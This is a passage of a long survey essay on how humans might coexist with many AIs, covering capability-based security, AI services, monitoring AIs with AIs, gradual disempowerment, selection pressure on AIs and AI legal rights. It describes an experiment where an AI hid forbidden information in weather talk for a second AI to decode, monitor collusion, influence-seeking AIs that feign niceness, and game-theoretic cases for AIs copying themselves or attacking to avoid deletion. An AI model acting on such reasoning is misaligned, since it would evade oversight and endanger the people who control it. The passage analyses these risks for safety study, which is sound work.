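Caplan's other points are harder to answer. In this world, ems vastly outnumber humans, who hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy, and the ems develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations. In the formula above, a large human share makes robbery attractive. The setting also conflicts with Hanson's advice about integration. It is hard to see many ems and humans becoming friends when ems live in virtual cities and a fast em experiences the minute a person takes to answer a question as almost seventeen hours.

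### Exchange between parties with limited powers

Hanson relied on law but said little about how anyone would enforce it against software. *Gaming the Future*, a book by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, proposes a technical foundation for enforcement. Its chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence that combines the skills of billions of people and institutions, largely through deals that each party accepts because it expects to gain. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann want to admit AIs to this system as new parties. Nobody would then have to decide which goals are right for everyone, which the builders of a steward must do.

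But an exchange is voluntary only if each side can refuse, and an AI that can break into any computer doesn't need the other side's consent. The book's model for preventing such break-ins is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a specific permission, called a *capability*. Good designers give each program only the permissions its job requires. An AI that pays a company's bills might have permission to read invoices and to spend up to a fixed amount from one account. It would have no way to empty the company's other accounts, even if it decided to.

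Mathematical proofs show that seL4 keeps programs apart as its designers intended. Duettmann's later essay, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, reports that autonomous systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This is good evidence that people can build software that is very hard to break into. But the proofs don't prevent an AI from talking a manager into raising its spending limit, or from paying a false invoice within that limit. The book proposes combining security with the methods employers use on people: choosing whom to hire, inspecting the work, rewarding cooperation and watching the results.

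For society as a whole, the book's model is the US Constitution, which gave each office limited powers and set the offices against one another. The framers accepted slower government in order to prevent tyranny. An AI that is a small player among many others would similarly gain by upholding the rules, because it needs the others' services. That reasoning depends on no AI becoming a large player and no group of AIs acting like one. Foresight Institute itself describes an experiment that shows how such a group might form. Researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft, which it was not supposed to disclose, and told it that it could talk about the weather. When someone asked about Microsoft shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers saw nothing suspicious, but a second AI decoded the warning and based its investment recommendation on it.

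The book also objects that the prospect of a steward AI could start a war, however well the AI would behave. If one country believes that another is about to complete an AI that will rule the world, it has a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The belief is dangerous even if no one can build such an AI.

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann concedes that a world of many AIs has serious dangers too. Many people could obtain the means for a biological or cyber attack on civilisation, some AI might always be attempting a takeover, and rivals could get stuck in arrangements that harm all of them. She weighs these against the dangers of central control, which include permanently fixed values and stagnation, both also raised by Bostrom, and a ruthless struggle for the top position. She argues that multipolar worlds have received too little attention, but doesn't claim to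 have shown that they are safer.

Her essay also suggests how AIs could make voluntary exchange easier. A personal AI could search for partners, negotiate terms and check whether the other side is likely to keep its word. Programs that can read one another's code might cooperate where humans would find it too risky because they can't read each other's minds. The same ability might help AIs plot together, so it matters whether humans can read the code too.

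### AI as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the assumption that very capable AI must be an agent with its own plans. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it only takes in a text, produces another and finishes. Drexler calls this a *bounded* task, one that uses limited resources and time. He expects AI to develop into *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of such systems that together can do anything people want done, including developing new services.

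AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as designing chips, testing algorithms and preparing benchmarks. As AIs take over more of these jobs, progress can become extremely fast without any one machine rewriting itself. AI would still supply the optimisation power in the equation from Bostrom's book, but that power would be spread over a whole industry. Drexler thinks AI research will probably remain too widespread for most of the world's AI ability to end up in one system.

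An AI service with a bounded task, such as booking a flight, has little use for extra resources. But the companies and states that use AI services pursue money and power over long periods, so Drexler worries less about what AIs might choose to do than about what people might do with them. He expects senior officials to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less in strategy than in battlefield tactics, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can just as well suggest it to a human.

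Drexler sees little reason to build a risky general agent if AI services can do the same work, but an investor might pay a great deal for an AI that makes money with hardly any supervision. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but questions many of his conclusions. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted events quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 are a problem for the hopeful version of his view, because developers had built general agents without waiting for a complete set of safe services.

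Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live with superintelligent agents that don't share its values. Bostrom had described "superpowers", such as the ability to hack or plan far better than everyone else, which only one agent can have at a time. Drexler distinguishes these from "supercapabilities", which only need to be enormous by today's standards. An AI that could conquer the world of 2019 in a week may be harmless in a world where the police have equally good AIs.

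The defenders would first hold simulated contests in which some AIs design attacks and others design defences. The simulations should favour the attackers, so that any defence that passes has a wide margin of safety. The defenders would then build the winning defences before anyone needs them, and give them ample resources. After that, they would continually watch for physical preparations for an attack and stop any they found. Drexler suggests tracking physical capabilities because an AI's intentions are harder to know than how many factories, laboratories and weapons it controls.

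These security services would do much of what Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to do, including surveillance on a very large scale. But humans would set the policy, and no single AI would run the whole system. Drexler gives three reasons for preferring this to a steward: people can't agree on a definition of human values, nobody would trust a machine to optimise the world, and powerful governments would probably strike before a steward could take over.

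He says much less about who would command the security services. He wants them to be impartial and acknowledges that this raises constitutional and legal questions, which he does not answer. He also allows that very rapid progress with secret tools could make one AI developer far more capable than the others. In that case, the institution directing the security services could become a singleton.

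### AIs that check other AIs

Human enforcers will need help from AIs they can't fully evaluate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, discussed this in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), using an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without references or trusted advisers. Some applicants want to help, others only want to please the child, and a few plan to steal everything, but they may all sound alike in an interview.

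Karnofsky hopes, among other things, that the applicants can evaluate one another, so that the child needs only to check simple facts. Suppose one AI writes a program for a bank, and a second AI earns a reward for each hidden flaw it can demonstrate. The bank's staff might never find a back door in a million lines of code, but if the second AI identifies the line and shows that a particular password opens every account, they can try the password themselves. Neither AI has to be trustworthy, provided that faults are hard to find but easy to confirm and the two AIs don't cooperate against the bank.

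Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. The staff could use AIs with different designs and training, and reward each for exposing another. Karnofsky is less sure, partly because of what he calls the King Lear problem. Lear had to predict how his daughters would behave once they had his kingdom, but he had only seen how they behaved while he ruled. Similarly, a company can see that its AIs behave well under human control, but it can't run a clean test of what they would do if they could take over.

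Karnofsky's other hopes would make the checking easier. Researchers might learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to detect deception. He gave this about even odds, even if advanced AI arrived within a decade. Developers could also limit what an AI tries to do. The instruction "write the code that this programmer would write" carries less risk of unpleasant surprises than "write whatever code achieves this goal". But he guessed that AIs without such limits would eventually be more useful, so a company that accepts the limits may lose customers to one that doesn't. He thought all of these hopes were more promising if developers were cautious than if they raced. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

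In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even if they were only about as capable as people. They could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. So even if Hanson is right that no single AI will pull ahead, humans could lose to many AIs that coordinate.

### What defenders must do everywhere

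Both an order among AIs and enforcement by human institutions need loyal AIs to contain disloyal ones, but an attacker can choose when and where to strike.

Suppose a rogue AI has one unit of force, its opponents have 99, and the rogue would win by successfully attacking any one of 1,000 places, such as biological laboratories and power grids. If protecting each place takes one unit, guarding them all in advance takes 1,000 units, about ten times what the defenders have. If protecting each place takes only a twentieth of a unit, they need 50 units and can guard them all. If they see the attack coming in time to move their forces, they need to protect only the place under attack. They can then succeed even if protecting it takes 50 units.

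So the outcome depends on assumptions about how many resources defence takes compared with attack, how many places the defenders must not lose, and how much warning they get. Drexler's design contests are meant to reduce the resources defence takes, and his surveillance is meant to give more warning. Neither would help much against a weapon that spreads before anyone notices it.

Getting warning of an attack usually requires information and powers far from the target. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* considers an AI that defends one home. Another AI could cut off its power or destroy its processor with a laser. To be sure of preventing this, the defender would have to watch and control much more of the world, perhaps all of it. A private owner can't do this without threatening the neighbours, but a police force can do some of it. This favours shared enforcement over leaving each household to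 rely on its own AI.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a defensive AI could not in practice operate outside the law, because the people who control it are legally liable for what it does. An AI that detects an attack from a foreign data centre may have to wait for permission to disable the computers there, while the attacker can act without permission. Legislatures could authorise some responses in advance, and agreements between states might cover foreign data centres. But giving defensive AIs more freedom to act without asking would also allow a disloyal one to do more damage.

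Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) is much more pessimistic. Herd supposes that many people have obedient AIs that can rapidly improve themselves. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AI becomes exponentially better at attack. A few vicious owners could ruin everyone, even if every AI does as it is told. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise says the main danger is the power AI gives people and easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue.

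Herd's conclusion depends heavily on the attacker being able to hide. Inspectors can find it if rapid improvement takes a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city, but they may find nothing until it is too late if an AI can improve as fast on a few thousand scattered computers. The attacker must also get ahead of everybody else combined, including defenders whose AIs are improving at the same time. Hanson's original doubt about this also applies to an AI that is trying to hide.

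The first attackers may also be weak. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model whose makers will replace it in a few months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of success. Others may attack because they overestimate their strength. Early failures would show defenders what to prepare for and might persuade governments to act, but only if none of the early attempts succeeds.

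### One AI able to take over, or many that choose not to

Carlsmith later distinguished two situations that people often conflate when arguing about takeover. In one, a single AI has a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, which he calls a *global vulnerability condition*, humans keep their power only because AIs choose not to seize it, because active efforts to restrict the AIs succeed, or both. A single AI able to take over is an extreme case of this condition. Even without such an AI, humanity might depend on the good behaviour of a million AIs, none of which could take over alone.

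An AI with only a modest chance of seizing power has more to weigh than one with a decisive advantage. Carlsmith compares the first to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with an even chance of getting away with it. She weighs the money against her present job, her dislike of lying and stealing, life on the run and the prospect of getting caught. An AI with a decisive advantage can ignore most of these considerations, because it expects to succeed and has so many routes to power that it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. For an AI with a modest chance, a satisfying legitimate role, a reluctance to deceive and good security may together be enough to stop it.

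Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if progress were very fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already have strengthened computer security and might be monitoring it, and competing projects would be close behind. But his hope of avoiding a single all-powerful AI rests on these other AIs, so humans would depend on them. They could fail because they had made a deal with the AI they were supposed to monitor, but they could also fail without one. If one company's AI went rogue and the authorities asked a second company's AI to help stop it, the second AI might pursue its own interests instead, without ever communicating with the first.

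Adding monitors helps only if they don't share faults. If three monitoring AIs each have a 10% chance of being disloyal, and the chances are independent, all three are disloyal 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, the chance that all three are disloyal is 10%, and the second and third monitors add no protection. Carlsmith expects copies to be highly correlated in this way, and models from different companies to be correlated too if the companies use similar training methods.

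He thinks the default path leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition. An AI order would remain in one permanently, because it is designed to have AIs enforce the law. Human institutions would have more room to reduce their dependence on AIs, since not every system used for enforcement has to be an agent with long-term goals. Some can be ordinary tools whose properties people can check for themselves. An AI that looks for back doors in a program, or judges whether a proposed action is suspicious, may need no goals beyond the next few minutes, so it would have little use for control of the world.

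## 2019–2025: How humans could lose their resources without a seizure

Even if an enforcer stopped every seizure, humans could still lose what they own by lawful means. A farmer might sell her land because the owner of a data centre can pay far more for it than she could earn from any crop. A shareholder might own part of a company that no person understands anymore. Between 2019 and 2025, several researchers argued that AIs could end up running the economy and the state through ordinary sales, hiring and government contracts, without needing to attempt a seizure.

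### Wealth that exists only on paper

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Police can count reported crimes much more easily than crimes they prevented. An AI that learns by trial and error will find ways to lower the reported number, such as discouraging people from reporting crimes. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want, because it can try an enormous number of strategies.

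He applies the same reasoning to property, since increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. Suppose a woman owns a tenth of a shipping company that AIs run, and wants to spend her dividends on cleaning up a river. If her AI advisers get good ratings when she is pleased, they may learn to send her encouraging reports while the river stays dirty. A court might call this fraud, but someone would have to discover it first, and the investigators may rely on AIs that also get good ratings for reassuring people.

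People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. Christiano thinks this would work until the system became too complicated for human reasoning to correct. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Any state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

The second half of his essay describes something closer to a seizure. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence will perform well because good performance earns it more influence. If developers give more responsibility to AIs that seem nice, an influence-seeking AI has a reason to seem nice. Such AIs might behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack, when society could not recover from many automated systems failing at once. Or there may be no visible catastrophe before a general gives an order and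 finds that the automated army ignores it.

Christiano attributed all this to a failure to build AIs that try to do what their operators want. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued that companies could leave humanity behind even if each company's AI mostly satisfied its own board.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story that begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's accounts and messages and recommending profitable decisions. Soon the software manages the staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

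The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another. A mine might sell metal to a robot manufacturer, whose robots build a power station, which supplies the mine. Eventually companies like these can get everything they need from one another, forming a network that Critch calls the *production web*. One of the companies then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

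Up to this point people are doing well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they need for an audit. Competition law doesn't help either, because its test is whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and consumers are getting excellent bargains. The companies' own directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

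Each company pursues something like maximum production in its industry, because its software learned from business practices that raised output. While humans were the main customers, producing more usually meant serving them. Once the companies sell mainly to one another, they have less need to please humans, and less of what they do benefits anyone. By the time everybody agrees this is a disaster, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

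In one of Critch's variations, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom as a result, so stricter countries must do the same or lose importance. Governments could then shut down the network only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

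All the versions end the same way because the pressure to produce continues no matter who does which job. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one company would not be enough, and that societies would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

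### Would loyal AIs let it happen?

Readers of Critch's post objected that he had described ordinary misalignment. A company whose AIs were loyal to its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would pay the proceeds to its shareholders, who could buy food with them. If farmland were running out, loyal AIs would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity. A loyal AI chief executive that foresaw a disaster would warn the board and help it negotiate an agreement with other companies. So at some point in Critch's story, they argued, an AI must stop serving its owner, and preventing that is the familiar problem of alignment.

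Critch replied that the boards would already have told their AIs to act without consulting them, because a company that stopped to discuss every decision would lose business. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, yet be unwilling to slow down alone. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. To adapt an example of his, an AI that protects its owner's interests in 99.99% of decisions has only a 37% chance of doing so 10,000 times in a row. That is much less worrying if the owner can correct the mistakes afterwards.

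Another reader pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning its own shareholders. An AI that faithfully serves such a company is not serving those shareholders.

Much of this dispute is about how far a company falls behind if it looks after people. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, and the other spends a little on people and grows by 19%. After 50 years, the second group is about 6,000 times as rich as it was, but its share of the two groups' total wealth has fallen from 50% to 40%. If it grows by only 10% a year, it is still 117 times as rich, but its share is 1.3%. At that slower rate, if land prices rise in step with total wealth, it can afford only about a fortieth as much land as at the start.

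Hanson's hope that owners can live on their capital is much more realistic in the first case. Critch's critics thought that preserving human values would be only a tiny disadvantage. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected a larger disadvantage early on, when companies whose only plan was to acquire more could quickly overtake the rest. Neither side had measurements. Humans could also buy shares in the faster companies, as long as those companies paid out when their owners wanted to spend the money.

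### The argument from natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a general reason why companies and AIs with no interest in people would win. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions that natural selection requires: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so selection can also act on web browsers or ideas.

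AIs meet all three conditions in this minimal sense. Companies give AIs different goals and restrictions. Developers copy successful models and reuse the data and designs that worked. Customers adopt some AIs and drop others. Variation may be the weakest of the three if a few models do most of the world's work, but even copies of one model can behave differently when given different instructions.

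*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) showed how much those instructions can matter. In each run, 20 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions they adapted from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

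Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where mistakes were expensive and fell from 37% to 10% where words were expensive. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned these changes. The second market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones, but the model usually got the sum wrong if it didn't write out its working. In a comparison group where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy did not fall.

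Hendrycks expects real markets to favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options, so on average it will earn more. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

Whether the lawbreakers spread depends on how many of them somebody removes. Suppose that in each round they multiply faster than honest AIs by a factor of 1 + a, and enforcers remove a fraction c of them. Their share grows if

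(1 + a) × (1 − c) > 1

AIs with a 10% growth advantage per round spread unless enforcers remove at least 9.1% of them per round. If they start as half of the population and enforcers remove none, they make up 87% after 20 rounds. If enforcers remove 15% per round, their share falls to 21% over the same period.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not breeding from aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. People can also reject AIs that seem deceitful or hungry for power. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army might breed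 them to be lethal. But Boudry and Friederich think the kind of evolution that Hendrycks fears would begin only if AIs "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision.

Hendrycks suggests that AIs may hide their selfishness from the people who select them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the suggestion doesn't explain how selfishness arises. Their answer is less helpful if selfishness arises for some other reason, such as the influence-seeking that Christiano describes. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment also shows that domestication has a limit, because breeders can expect to get only the traits they check for. The researchers controlled every replacement, but the agents in one market became almost useless at arithmetic because nobody there selected for accuracy.

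In 2026 the scientists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two of them evolutionary biologists, revived the argument. Boudry explains in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control selection and reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry thinks AI is further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three scientists answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people will judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite research in which AIs copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this was not evolution, but self-copying is one of the abilities that evolution without breeders would require. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable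 AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a group of AIs has become able to evolve.

### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence, without a coup, as AIs replace people in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence institutions both deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and simply because the institutions can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

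In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people want it and earn the money to buy it. If AIs do the work, less of that money reaches people, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which humans stay rich or become richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AIs can use these more profitably.

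Governments have depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. An automated force would remove that check and might stop a protest before it began. Whoever commands the force could also stage a coup more easily, but citizens could lose influence even if every government stayed within its constitution.

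A hypothetical government cares only about its budget. It collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from workers. A school programme costs 3 units and raises workers' tax payments by 5%, or 4 units, so the government keeps the programme. Later, AI companies pay 95 units and workers pay 5. The same programme now brings in only a quarter of a unit, so the government closes it. A strike by workers would now threaten 5% of the government's revenue, down from 80%.

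Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Citizens of such states tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, although it was already one before it found the oil. But oil replaces only taxes, whereas AIs could also replace soldiers and officials.

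In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) doubts that the people in charge would agree to the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Economic and political elites have needed workers throughout history. Once they don't, they would have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. Kulveit and colleagues see a problem even if the payments begin, because citizens would come to depend on the state for their income at a time when it no longer needed them for revenue.

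Voters would still be a majority while this happened, so they could try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, and governments to fear falling behind other states. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

A state with less reason to serve its citizens will not necessarily stop serving them. Retired people do no military service and usually pay less tax than workers, yet governments still compete for their votes. But retired people live among workers who expect to grow old, and a whole population without work would have no such allies. Loyal AI advisers could warn citizens that they were losing influence and help them organise, but a warning would not restore the bargaining power that came from their work.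 Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track, among other things, how many major corporate decisions AIs make. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping humans from losing influence.

### What competition does to each of the three futures

In an AI order, the law might protect human property perfectly while the human share of wealth shrank towards zero. Even if AIs that value the rules founded the order, selection could gradually replace them with AIs that are good at evading the rules.

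Competition and automation both weaken human enforcement. Governments that limit automation risk falling behind those that don't, and each time an AI replaces a police officer or judge, the government depends less on people. Governments could avoid this race by agreeing on common limits, as they have for some weapons, but each would gain by breaking the agreement unless the others could detect it.

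A steward AI with no rivals could ignore these pressures. It could reserve farmland for people even if a data centre there would produce a hundred times more. But it must also have no rivals among its own subordinates. Hendrycks warns of *goal subordination*, in which an AI divides its task among other AIs whose own aims distort the result. Parts of a human government can also work against each other. In 2010 one US government agency encouraged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. If a steward's subordinates had to compete for computing power, selection could favour those best at getting it.

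The steward's loyalty would still depend on its values, so Christiano's problem would be severe if its builders had trained it to raise reported happiness.

### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AIs and humans band together against any AI that tries to dominate the rest. He calls this alliance an *AI Leviathan*, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up power in return for protection. It would be an AI order that humans join by consent.

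Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for AIs to cooperate openly before anyone needs them. The designers of the internet left security for later, and engineers have been patching it for decades. The model for this cooperation is a feature of human groups that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described. Humans can gang up on a bully, and weapons allow a weak person to defeat a strong one, so tyrants are less secure among humans than among many other social animals. Among capuchin monkeys, for example, the strongest male eats first and takes what he wants.

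Hendrycks acknowledges that the alliance, like Hanson's shared law, fails if one member is more powerful than the rest combined. Power is often very unequal, and he notes that eight billionaires own as much as the poorer half of humanity. Weapons protect weak humans from strong ones, but he warns that there may be no equivalent against advanced AIs if they have few vulnerabilities. AIs that can cooperate to stop a tyrant can also cooperate against humans, so the alliance replaces the danger from one AI with the danger that the whole system turns on people or fails.

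The proposal would also work better against seizures than against the production web. A company that grows by lawful trade is not trying to dominate anyone by force, so the alliance would have no reason to stop it unless the alliance's rules also limited growth or reserved resources for people. The alliance's AI members would then have to keep supporting rules that restricted them.

Hendrycks thinks humans must stay involved to prevent the AIs from conspiring, but he sees little that humans could offer in return. He gives corals as an encouraging example, since they shelter algae and receive up to 90% of the organic material the algae produce. But the algae get protection and nutrients they need, whereas advanced AIs would work more efficiently without humans. Hendrycks suggests that developers could build AIs that function properly only while people are doing well. He suggests this as a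 short-term measure, because AIs that escaped the requirement would have an advantage over those that kept it.

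## 2024–2026: Legal rights for AIs as a way to keep the peace

Hendrycks saw little that humans could offer AIs in return for cooperation. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think humans could offer a lot, but that present law stops AIs from accepting it. An AI can't own a bank account or enforce a promise. It belongs to a company, which may retrain or delete it at will, and the police and courts would take the company's side if the AI resisted. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024, Salib and Goldstein argue that this arrangement pushes humans and AIs towards violence. They want sufficiently capable AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything, since companies already have these rights without being conscious.

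### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are partly misaligned, can predict how humans will react, and have abilities within a wide range around human level. Humans could switch off a much weaker AI, and a much stronger one would not need anything the law offered.

Suppose a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%. The company gains by deleting its current AI. An AI that foresees this has a reason to copy itself to other computers, or to disable the people who could stop it. The company would keep the benefit of the replacement, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to help the company, possibly everyone.

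The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Each can attack or leave the other alone. An attack by humans includes deleting or retraining the AIs, and an attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
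| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and end up with a total of 2,000, instead of the 6,000 they would have had if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

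The result depends on the assumption that a one-sided attack brings more than peace does. If such an attack brought only 2,500, because it often failed or destroyed most of what it won, each side would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such models are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

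Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect deletion.

### A bare right not to be harmed

An obvious remedy is a law against deleting AIs or changing their goals. The company could still make an AI work for it all day, but it would have to treat the AI somewhat better. Salib and Goldstein model this by moving 1,500 from humans to AIs in the case where humans are hostile and AIs are not. An AI that obeys now gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans get 3,500 from exploiting it, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone, so they exploit it, the AI obeys, and neither side attacks.

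This peace would keep humans safe only while they treated AIs fairly badly. If people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AIs, an AI could get 5,000 by attacking humans but only 3,000 by continuing to obey.

It is also fragile. The law has to transfer more than 1,000 to the AIs, or they will prefer war. It also has to leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the AIs and invite an attack. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer works, because giving the AIs more than 1,000 leaves humans with less than 2,999. Nobody will know the real payoffs precisely enough to rely on such a margin.

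Even a suitable transfer would work only if the AIs believed it would last. Humans would always have a reason to repeal this right, because everything it gives to AIs comes from humans.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Trade can make both sides better off, but it has a prisoner's dilemma of its own. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each have 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they complete an honest exchange. If one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Without a court, each expects the other to cheat, so neither bothers to negotiate. If the victim can sue, the court orders compensation and both sides pay legal costs, leaving each with 2. Cheating then leaves the cheat with less than the 3 from an honest exchange.

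Humans and AIs couldn't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But they could make ordinary contracts, under which an AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If the owner of the computers refused to provide the time, the rest of society would carry on as before, so a judge could order the owner to provide it.

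An attack still brings 5,000 and a single exchange only 3. But the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But both studies concern people whose work and abilities are broadly similar, so they can't show what happens when one side becomes vastly more productive than the other.

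In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asks Salib whether reputation could keep the peace without new rights for AIs. Salib answers that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. It also does little for an AI whose owner can legally take all its money. A company in that position would struggle to build a business, however good its reputation.

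Rights to trade don't guarantee peace. If an AI expects humans to attack anyway, its payoff is 1,000 for attacking and zero for waiting. For peace to hold, each side has to believe the other prefers trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still so weak that humans could take everything they produce. Giving up that advantage would show that humans mean to cooperate.

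They aren't very worried about granting the rights too soon, because they expect people to withdraw them if AIs attempt a takeover. This reassures humans but weakens the signal, because an AI can rely less on rights that people can easily withdraw.

### What future trade is worth

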